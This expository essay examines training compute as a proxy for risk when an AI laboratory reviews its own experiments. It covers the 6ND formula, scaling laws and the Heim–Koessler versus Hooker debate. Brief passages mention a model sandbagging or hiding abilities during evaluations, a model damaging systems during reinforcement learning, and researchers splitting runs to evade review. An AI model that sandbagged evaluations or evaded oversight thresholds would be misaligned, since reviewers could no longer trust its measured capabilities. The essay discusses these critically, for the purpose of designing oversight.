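# Training compute as a measure of how risky a machine-learning experiment is

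## What is training compute, and what would it decide about an experiment?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to compare models and to predict how well a larger one will perform, and some governments use it to identify models that deserve closer attention. An AI developer could also use it to decide which of its own experiments to examine before they start.

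Developers need some rule of that kind because they run so many experiments. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, reports over 100 test runs behind SmolLM3, a language model small enough for a phone. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained 1,536 tiny models for each of the two methods they compared, to decide what mixture of web pages a bigger model should learn from. A large laboratory may have hundreds of runs planned and only a few people able to judge whether one is dangerous, and those people will read most of the plans badly if they have to read them all.

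A simple rule would sort the runs into three review tiers by compute. Below 10²¹ operations, the researcher logs the run and starts it. Between 10²¹ and 10²³, a colleague reads a short plan and can ask questions. Above 10²³, the run waits for a full review by a panel, which looks at the model's security, the planned tests and the conditions for stopping. These cut-offs are illustrative, but some proposals for international treaties also use compute tiers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways to enforce such treaties, includes one that would regulate training above 10²² operations and prohibit it above 10²⁴.

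The rule fits on an index card, but nobody can apply it without knowing which operations to count.

### From parameters to operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program has the model predict each next token in a text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first and usually longest stage, pre-training, uses a huge body of general text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. An experiment's base model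 is the trained model it starts from. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

The cost of all this is surprisingly easy to estimate. Each token that passes through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. That pass produces the guess. Correcting the parameters takes another pass, backwards through the layers, and costs twice as much. The reason appears in a derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation. At every layer the program has to work out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can hand the correction back to the layer before, and also how the error depends on the layer's own parameters. Each of these calculations costs two more operations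 per parameter. The sum is six, which gives the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, C is 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹¹), or about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Under the illustrative rule, this run goes to full review, and the laboratory can know that before training starts.

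The factor of six is as much a convention as a measurement. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) takes it from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and notes that the true figure varies with the implementation. The formula also leaves out some computation, such as the part of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to the others) that grows with the square of the text's length. Because each tier spans a hundredfold range of compute, such errors matter only for experiments close to a boundary between tiers.

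### A total, not a speed

Chips work mostly on numbers with a decimal point, and one operation on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Makers rate their chips in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating is then the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that rate for a week.

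No chip runs flat out for a week. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, put their own utilisation at 41 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the 30-billion-parameter run would need about 10,000 chip-days on A100s. The laboratory could use 100 chips for 100 days or 1,000 chips for ten, and the total would be the same, so a rule keyed to FLOP treats the two plans alike. (Some papers give the total in petaflop-days, meaning 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day. That unit also measures distance, in spite of its name, and the example comes to 1,250 of them.)

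The Olmo 3 figures also allow a rough check on the formula. The team's 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip at 41 per cent utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for this class of chip. At that speed, the model performed about 8 per cent more operations per token than 6N, which is a good result for so crude a formula. But the 30-billion-parameter run clears the 10²³ line by the same margin, so a researcher could use the discrepancy to argue that the run belongs a tier lower, and a reviewer could use it to argue that the run should stay where it is.

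### What counts as an experiment

People in a laboratory use "experiment" for quite different activities. The most common is probably training a small throwaway model from scratch to find out whether some change helps. Hugging Face's standard test of this kind trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight chips about a day and a half. By the formula, it uses 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

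A fine-tune can use less compute than that and produce a far more useful model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 3.4 billion tokens for teaching a model of 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, which comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half as much as one throwaway test. The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate in advance. The model first generates its attempts, at two operations per parameter for each token, then learns from them at six, and the length of the attempts can change during training. A full pre-training run is at the high end of the range. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 5.5 trillion tokens. Some experiments involve no training. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, uses inference compute, sometimes a great deal, but no training compute.

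Most published figures for training compute leave out nearly all of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* observes that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or post-training. That convention is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know about finished models, but a laboratory that used it to review experiments would be looking at the smaller part of its own work. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the experiments' share of actual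 FLOP is probably somewhat lower. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the estimate, based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year.

So an internal rule has to count each experiment separately, which it can do in two ways. An experiment's own compute is the compute it uses for training. Its cumulative compute also includes all the compute anyone used earlier to train the base model. The two are equal when an experiment trains a model from scratch. But when an experiment fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, its own compute is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and its cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 60,000 times as much.

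| Experiment | Parameters and tokens | Own compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Tier by own compute | Tier by cumulative compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-mixture test, Baniecki and colleagues | 60 million; 2 billion | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | the same | log | log |
| Standard design test, Hugging Face | 1 billion; 45 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | the same | log | log |
| Small fine-tune of the 30-billion model (illustrative) | 30 billion; 10 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²³ | log | full review |
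| Post-training of Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion; 45 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²³ | short review | full review |
| Pre-training of Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues | 32 billion; 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | the same | full review | full review |
| Evaluation of the 30-billion model (illustrative) | 30 billion; no training | 0 | 1.1 × 10²³ | log | full review |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for Olmo 3 7B as 5.93 trillion for pre-training, 150 billion for an intermediate stage and 45 billion for post-training. If the model passes over the post-training data once, as the table assumes, post-training adds less than 1 per cent to the total compute. This agrees with Heim and Koessler, who found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case, excluding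 a small robotics model at 200 per cent. However, this share reflects developers' usual practice and is not fixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget on small chess-playing models. For one model, the share that should go to reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew.

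Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute) describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that measuring again for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden on companies. The last reason is much weaker inside a laboratory, which already schedules and logs its own runs. Counting only pre-training would also be of little help there, because reviewers need to sort experiments on the same base model, and those would all get the same number.

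### Where harm can arise

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, so judging an experiment's risk depends on two different facts about it. A one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $10,000 of damage carries the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100 million. A reviewer may still worry more about the second, and few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

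An experiment can cause harm at three points. The first is during the run, when, for instance, a model in reinforcement learning with access to real computers can damage systems it was not supposed to reach. The second is when staff use the resulting model internally to write code or produce data for the next model, which can spread its faults into other work even if no customer has used it. The third is after release or theft, when outsiders can use the model for their own purposes.

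Most writing on compute thresholds is about the last of these, and only some of its arguments apply equally well to experiments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that training compute predicts risk poorly because it takes no account of how models spread through the economy. This is a serious objection to judging released products by their compute, but a much weaker one for an experiment whose model won't be released, where the risk depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. The arguments about theft apply directly. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who estimates compute beforehand can have strong security in place before a large run begins, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

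### A proxy and its two errors

Nobody can tell from an experiment's plan how likely or how severe any harm would be. Compute would serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that risk. How good a proxy it is depends on how closely it tracks risk, and proxies that are easy to measure are usually less accurate. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts training compute, which developers can measure reliably but which may track risk poorly, with statistics on how people use a model after release, which may track risk well but are hard to get. Usage statistics can't inform a decision made before the run, because they don't exist yet. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy".

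Any proxy makes two kinds of error: missed hazards, where the rule lets a dangerous experiment through without review, and needless reviews, where it delays a harmless one. A missed hazard seems worse, since it could do lasting damage, while a needless review wastes an afternoon. That is a reason to set the cut-off low, but a very low one would fill the reviewers' limited time with harmless runs and leave them little time to examine dangerous ones. If the laboratory lowered its first cut-off from 10²¹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, each of Hugging Face's standard tests would need a short review, and a project like SmolLM3 could send the reviewers dozens of them for one phone-sized model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes the same difficulty in public policy, where limits tight enough to stop attacks that use small models would also disrupt a good deal of ordinary academic and business computing.

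Counting only an experiment's own compute makes missed hazards more likely, because a brief fine-tune of a powerful model can get as low a figure as training a toy model. Cumulative compute is more likely to lead to unnecessary reviews, since every small adjustment of that powerful model goes to the full panel. Neither count can distinguish between two experiments of the same size on the same base model. Training on ten million tokens might teach the 30-billion-parameter model to lay out tables neatly or to break into computer networks, and the formula gives 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for both.

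## Why should more training compute mean more risk?

The case for using compute to measure risk rests on what large amounts of it usually produce, since compute cannot show what an experiment is for. Heim and Koessler argue from a chain of three correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning they predict text better. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, so they can do more tasks and do them better. More capable models tend to pose more risk. Each correlation has exceptions, so compute tracks risk less closely than it tracks loss. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy for risk, though they still recommend using it.

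The evidence gets weaker at each step from compute to risk. Researchers have tested the relation between compute and loss in hundreds of controlled training runs. They also have data on compute and test scores for thousands of finished models, but those models differ in many other ways. The evidence linking capability to risk is mostly argument rather than measurement.

### Compute and loss

To measure loss, a program runs the model on a text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

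*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute, for example, lowers the loss by about the same percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A single number can sum up a training run only if other design choices matter little, and the paper found that choices such as the network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range.

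Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both shrink as the model and its data grow.

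The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose a laboratory trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, so C = 6ND = 120N² and N = √(C/120). With 10²³ FLOP, this gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens, almost the same as the 30-billion-parameter run that went to full review under the illustrative rule. The model's limited size adds 0.11 to the loss and the limited data adds 0.21, for a total of 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.21 = 2.01. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the additions fall to 0.05 and 0.11, and the loss is 1.85.

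| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.34 | 2.31 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 580 billion | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |

A hundred times more compute halves the part of the loss that compute can reduce, from 0.32 to 0.16. This improvement looks small because no amount of compute could have removed the other 1.69. It raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from 13.4 to 15.7 per cent.

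The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these runs badly, in large part because β had been rounded from 0.2849. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, going from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP still lowers the loss, but by 0.12, a quarter less than in the worked example.

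A model's performance also depends on how the laboratory divides compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for a bigger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a run with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. That would save a lot of money, but a factor of two makes little difference to a rule whose tiers each span a hundredfold range of compute.

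The formula also predicts the losses of models larger than those it was fitted to fairly well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a fit to 221 of the Hoffmann runs, all with at most 4 billion parameters, that predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of 1.3 per cent. At a loss of 2, that is about 0.03, or a quarter of the corrected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), however, the original type of formula did worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted.

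A typical small experiment will have a higher loss than a scaling law predicts, because the law describes well-tuned runs and small tests are not tuned so thoroughly. For a reviewer this error is harmless, since the model is weaker than its compute suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure such as the size of each adjustment. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. It became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

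### From loss to test scores

Lower loss matters for risk only if a model that predicts text better can also do more, and in controlled comparisons it generally can. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which produce one token after another, with several kinds of diffusion model, which fill in a text over several steps. The types with lower loss also had higher average accuracy across eight tests. The researchers dropped three other tests because models this small scored no better on them than chance or noise. Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with the same loss have the same capabilities even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as their training data are the same. A series of experiments that compares designs on one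 dataset meets this condition, but many experiments change the data.

Finished models from different developers also differ in data, methods and date. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models. They estimated each model's compute as 6ND and regressed the scores on compute, release period and developer. Together, the three factors accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores. They divided this among the factors with a Shapley decomposition, which averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. Compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation among all models, and for 45 per cent among those of ten major developers. The developer's own methods, the "secret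 sauce" of the title, accounted for 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample.

These shares may make compute look weaker than it is. In the regression, ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would take a model from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent. Compute also could not have explained much of the remaining variation, because it can't account for differences between models with the same compute figure. When Mertens and colleagues could not find a token count for a fine-tuned model, they used that of its base model, and 770 models on the public leaderboard they drew from derive from 211 base models.

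Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models, the best of their time. That figure comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which differ about 5,000-fold in compute. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other large proprietary models are outside estimates, but compute remained the main driver when the team left out all such estimates. However, a tenfold increase in compute added less than half as much to the log-odds among the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute as among the 61 below the median. The study also excludes reasoning models, whose scores depend on inference compute as well.

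The most awkward result for an internal rule is that models from the same developer vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. That factor covers most of the width of one illustrative tier. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024), however, found that about 100 public models followed a common pattern, except that model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. A laboratory that keeps to one family can therefore expect a tighter relation between compute and capability than the whole market has, though the factor of 41 suggests that it shouldn't expect a very tight one.

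A reviewer may need to estimate only how high a model could score, not its exact score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated such ceilings from about 7,000 post-trained models. They defined the ceiling for each amount of pre-training compute as the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems. They also fitted ceilings to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so ceilings fitted to earlier models were too low for later ones.

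Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models quite often scored below smaller ones, while the ceilings after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This favors cumulative compute over an experiment's own compute as a measure of risk, because the ceiling depends on what went into the base model. But the ceilings show only what people had achieved with the methods of the time, and the team acknowledges that a new kind of post-training could raise them.

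### Abilities that jump, or go backwards

A broad test averages over many tasks, which hides how irregular the results on individual tasks can be. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites earlier findings that researchers can predict aggregate scores from compute, while results on individual tasks remain noisy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest it was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, jumped, or got steadily worse. Results also depended on the set-up. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used a different architecture and fewer answer choices.

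Performance on a task can get steadily worse as models get larger, which is known as inverse scaling. This can happen when a tempting wrong answer is common in the training text, because a better predictor learns that answer better. There is no reason to expect inverse scaling to be common among dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler add that performance on some of the tasks that showed inverse scaling recovered with still larger models.

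Sudden jumps in ability are more worrying than steady gains, because a series of harmless runs might give no warning that the next will be dangerous. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, a task might need ten tokens in a row to be right. If the chance of getting each one right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a jump.

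This explanation covers only some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points to sharp changes that also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples, and inside models during one training run. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level, however one scores them. This partly supports the case for compute. If compute predicts loss, a laboratory that knew the level for an ability could estimate how large a run would reach it, but to find that level it would first need a model that has the ability.

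The dispute also matters less for safety than for science. Heim and Koessler note that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as the exact answer to a mathematics problem. People who want to cause harm care about such results too, because a program for breaking into a computer is of little use if one line in ten is wrong. When smooth progress in the parts makes the whole suddenly work, the danger is sudden too, even if the jump is an artefact of the score. A laboratory could watch a measure that improves smoothly for advance warning, but Heim and Koessler caution that the right one is hard to find.

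### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give three reasons why a more capable model should be riskier. People can misuse it for more dangerous purposes. If it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, it can pursue them more effectively. A better model also attracts more users, who rely on it more heavily, so any fault in it affects more people. The second reason applies most directly to experiments, since a model may act on unintended goals during the run.

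Heim and Koessler qualify the argument about reliance in a footnote. More capable models also tend to be more accurate and harder to trick, so they fail less often, even though each failure does more harm. They say there isn't enough data yet to tell which effect is larger. For this kind of harm, more training compute could therefore mean either more risk or less.

There is some direct evidence that larger models are more harmful in some ways. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites studies in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorised more rare items from their training data, which makes leaks of private information more likely. But Hooker points out that these effects appear in models trained with far less compute than the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations at which the European Union and the United States had set their thresholds.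 The effects are also fairly mild compared with the harms those thresholds are meant to address.

Heim and Koessler list several things besides the model that determine risk: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it and how capable they are, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. Each has a counterpart inside a laboratory. Two identical copies of a model have the same training compute, but one that can run programs on the company's servers poses a different risk from one on a machine with no network connection. Good security or close monitoring lowers the risk of either copy without changing that compute.

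A rough calculation shows how much these factors weaken the link between compute and risk. Suppose compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in capability, the figure from Mertens and colleagues, and capability explains half of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the second figure, and it may well be too high. If compute affects risk only through capability, and the relations are roughly linear, the shares multiply, and compute explains 16 per cent of the variation in risk. A reviewer who used compute to judge which of two similar experiments was riskier would do little better than chance.

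The calculation is less of a problem when experiments differ widely in compute. The largest Olmo 3 model took over a million times as much compute as one of the tiny models that Baniecki and colleagues trained. With a gap that large, other factors would have to differ a great deal before the smaller experiment became the riskier one, at least when both models are trained from scratch and do the same kind of work.

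### Hooker's objection and the reply

Hooker calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concludes that thresholds as governments have set them are likely to fail. One of her reasons is that better data, training methods and architectures keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve. Smaller models now regularly outperform larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. A new architecture could disrupt the relation altogether, as neural networks for images did in 2012.

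The other part of her argument is about prediction. A government that sets a threshold needs to know when particular dangers will appear, but she argues that scaling laws hold reliably only for loss. Many of the laws are based on fewer than 100 models, and people use them to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, where small errors grow. She allows that some abilities are more predictable than others, and mentions that code generation has followed a fairly predictable course over ten orders of magnitude of compute, which is somewhat relevant to a laboratory worried about hacking.

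Hooker's comparisons of large and small models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure size by parameter count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B as having trained on 15 trillion tokens and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion. By the usual formula, that is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Llama has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but used more than twice the compute, so a compute rule would rank the two correctly. Her broader point still holds, since the compute needed for a given score has also fallen.

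Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They think a threshold should pick out models for a closer look and exclude the many that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and that capability evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Even a crude filter can save a lot of work. They also expect the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to move the threshold, but they concede that compute might one day stop being a useful proxy for risk.

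The two sides largely agree on the facts, and both accept that compute alone is not enough for choosing safeguards. The reply is convincing about models above the threshold, where a false alarm leads only to an evaluation that finds nothing. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, which never get that evaluation. Heim and Koessler can accept missing some of these because, in the legal system they have in mind, most requirements don't depend on compute, and rules on particular uses, liability and criminal law apply to models of every size. An experiment below a laboratory's lowest cut-off has no such protections unless the laboratory creates them, so the same crude filter is riskier inside a company than in a statute.

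### Applying the chain to one experiment

The studies behind the chain from compute to risk mostly compare general-purpose language models trained by similar methods. A pre-training run that follows a laboratory's usual recipe fits that description well. The laboratory can fit a scaling law to its earlier runs and expect a run with a hundred times the compute to produce a clearly more capable model.

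The argument that more compute means more risk fits specialised models badly. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of particle-physics data. The law was fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted the losses of five larger runs, at up to 113 times the compute, to within 1 per cent. But the loss measures how well a model handles particle-physics data. The largest run used 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as a standard Hugging Face design test, and a reviewer cannot tell from compute alone which of the two models could do more harm.

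For a fine-tuned model, the evidence linking compute to risk applies to the base model. Cumulative compute gives a fair idea of how capable the fine-tuned model could be, but none of the scaling laws in this argument covers what fine-tuning adds, which may be a lot of capability for very little compute.

Compute is hardest to use as a measure of risk when an experiment tests a new training method, because the method is meant to change the relation between compute and loss. Suppose a researcher tries a method on a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP, and it is ten times as efficient as the old one. The model will perform like one trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP under the old method. The illustrative rule would have sent a run of that size to the full panel, but for this one a colleague only reads a short plan, and the researcher discovers the gain from the loss some days into the run. Most tests of new methods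 end in small gains or none, but nobody can tell from the compute which ones will be exceptions.

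## What makes compute easier to use than other measures of risk?

The main reason to use compute despite its loose connection to risk is that a laboratory can calculate it before an experiment starts, at almost no cost. Heim and Koessler list both of these advantages and three others: lowering compute generally means accepting a weaker model, outsiders can check it, and it rises in proportion to what a run costs. But they had regulators in mind, and some of these advantages matter much less to a company reviewing its own experiments.

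### The advantages inside a laboratory

Compute is at least as easy to measure inside a laboratory as outside. The researcher has to specify the model's size and the amount of data to start the run, and the program that assigns chips to jobs can record how many chips each job used and for how long. Compute is also a single number, whereas the quality of training data has many aspects and no agreed unit. Cumulative compute takes more work to measure, because the laboratory has to record which model each experiment started from. The laboratory may have to guess the base model's compute if that model came from another company.

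For experiments, the most valuable advantage of compute is that researchers can estimate it before a run. Some precautions make sense only at that stage, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or cutting off the model's access to the internet. Similarly, *The California Report* points out that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to follow rules on training data if the developer learns only after release that they apply. Heim and Koessler expect good advance estimates because the largest runs need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A researcher has less reason to estimate compute carefully for a run that costs a few hundred dollars, and may extend the run if early results look promising. The laboratory would therefore need to pause any run that reaches the next cut-off without the right review.

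Researchers can't cut compute by much without losing capability, but they can cut it slightly to get under a rule's cut-off. Suppose a researcher wants to keep the 30-billion-parameter run out of full review, and cuts its data from 600 to 540 billion tokens. Its compute falls from 1.08 to 0.97 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cut-off. By the corrected scaling law, the loss rises by only 0.004, so the model is practically as capable as the original. A hundredfold cut from 10²³ FLOP would raise the loss by about 0.28, which no researcher would accept just to avoid full review.

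Splitting the run would work even better. The researcher could train on 300 billion tokens, save the model, and continue on the other 300 billion as a separate experiment. Each half's own compute would be 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, so each would get only a short review. Using cumulative compute prevents this, since the count for the second half includes the first.

Rules that depend on the type of data create further loopholes. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. A laboratory with a special threshold for hacking data, for example, would have the same problem.

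Outside verification matters much less inside a laboratory. Regulators value it because a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data, but a laboratory's reviewers are colleagues who can read the code. They still benefit from a figure that doesn't depend on the researcher's opinion. The California report warns, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may have little effect if the people it covers decide for themselves whether it applies. Researchers who classify their own experiments have an obvious reason to call them harmless, but they can't easily dispute records of chip use.

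Heim and Koessler welcome the link between compute and cost because it spares start-ups and universities, which cannot afford the largest runs. Within a single company, the link helps keep reviews in proportion to the cost of experiments. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost $7 million, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs $70,000 and a run of 10²¹ costs $700. A review that takes five people a day each might cost the company $5,000, which is a modest addition to the $70,000 run but seven times the cost of the $700 one. Comparing these costs is a sensible way to budget for reviews, though a $700 experiment could still be dangerous enough to justify one.

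### How the alternatives compare

Every common alternative lacks at least one of these advantages. The ratings of how closely each measure tracks risk come from a first-pass ranking by Heim and Koessler, based on their judgement rather than on data. They did not rate money spent, so its place in the table rests on the assumption that it tracks risk no better than compute does.

| Measure | When it becomes available | Cost to obtain | How closely it tracks risk | How it can mislead |
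| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before the run | Almost nothing | Medium | Harmless and harmful training of the same size get the same figure |
| Capability evaluations | During or after training; beforehand for the base model only | Considerable staff time and some inference compute | Medium to high | Testers can miss an ability, or a model can hide one |
| Direct risk estimates | Before the run, with great uncertainty | A lot of expert time | High | Experts have little past data and can overlook a way for harm to occur |
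| Parameter count | Before the run | Almost nothing | Low to medium | It ignores the amount of training data |
| Money spent | Budget before the run, actual cost afterwards | Very little | No better than compute | Prices vary between contracts and fall over time |
| Number of users | Usually after release | Little | High for some risks, low for others | An unreleased model has hardly any users, but thieves can still steal it |

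Capability evaluations are the strongest alternative to compute because they measure something closer to harm, but they are hard to do well. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and a tester who fails to find a dangerous ability has not proved that it is absent. Companies can choose tests that make a model look weak, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler also object that evaluations come too late, since nobody can test a model before it exists. That objection is weaker for experiments than for new models, because many experiments start from a base model that the laboratory can test beforehand. One evaluation could serve for hundreds of experiments on that base model, though it would not show what each experiment adds.

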